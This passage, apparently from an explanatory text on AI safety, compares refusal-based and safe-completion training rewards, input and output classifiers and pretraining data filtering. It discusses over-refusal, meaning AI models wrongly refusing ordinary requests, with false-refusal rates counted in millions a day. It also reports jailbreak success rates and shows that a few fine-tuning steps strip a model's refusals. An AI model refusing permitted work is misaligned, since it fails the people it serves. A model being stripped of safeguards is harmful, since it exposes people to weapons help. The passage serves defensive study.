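| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 2.5% |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.9% |
| General explanation and advice on better locks | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 96.6% |

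An answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal with a helpfulness score of zero would also get no reward, so it would do no better than a dangerous answer. OpenAI avoids this by giving credit for indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. Bai and colleagues wanted similar behaviour from their assistant in 2022.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its predecessor o3 and also ran a controlled comparison of the two kinds of training. It reported that safe completions were more helpful, and safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less severe, a difference that a count of failures would not show. The new reward corrects harmlessness training's error of giving any refusal a high score. It still relies on a judge to recognise danger, and partial answers may be hard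 to judge because harmless pieces can add up to something dangerous.

### Filters in practice

A filter can block a harmful answer whatever caused it, including an error in the reward. No fast filter can protect every possible model, but developers can measure how well a filter protects their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic trained filters for prompts and answers on synthetic examples generated from written rules, focusing on chemical and biological weapons.

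Anthropic tested the filters with 10,000 computer-generated prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards. The filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), examines most conversations with a first check that needs little computation and sends only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more. Anthropic reports that the newer system refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests.

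For a service with a billion harmless requests a day, a rate of 0.38% would mean 3.8 million mistaken refusals and a rate of 0.05% would mean 500,000. The developer can tolerate such errors more easily if the filters cover only a few very dangerous subjects.

The reduction from 86% to 4.4% is much larger than most changes to training have achieved, but these filters address the narrow problem of detecting recognisable information about weapons. Flattery or support for a delusion is harder to identify in a single message. A filter also works only on the developer's service, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without one.

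### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

People who download a model can also train it further, and a little training can undo its refusals. In one test by Qi and colleagues, six training steps raised a chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a similar test, the team largely prevented this by penalising changes to the first five tokens of an answer, which held the rate to 4.6%. But this works only when the developer controls the further training, as with a paid fine-tuning service.

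Unlike these measures, removing dangerous material from the pretraining data can keep a model from learning the facts that a harmful answer requires. Preference training makes such an answer less likely and a filter blocks it, but both leave the model able to produce it. A model that never learned the facts would have to guess them, however willing it was to comply. If dangerous instructions depended on ten such details and the model had a one in five chance of guessing each, it would get them all right about once in ten million attempts.

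In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with documents relevant to biological threats removed. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computation. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted subject, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

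Filtering the data has its own drawbacks. A developer must choose what to remove before an expensive training run and can't easily correct a mistake afterwards. A filter that removes too much could also make a model less useful to biologists. Models trained on the filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and a model with access to a search engine might find that information online.

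The approach is suited to preventing harms that depend on rare technical knowledge. It offers little protection against replies that are abusive or encourage a suicidal user, because a model can write them with the ordinary language it needs for almost everything else.
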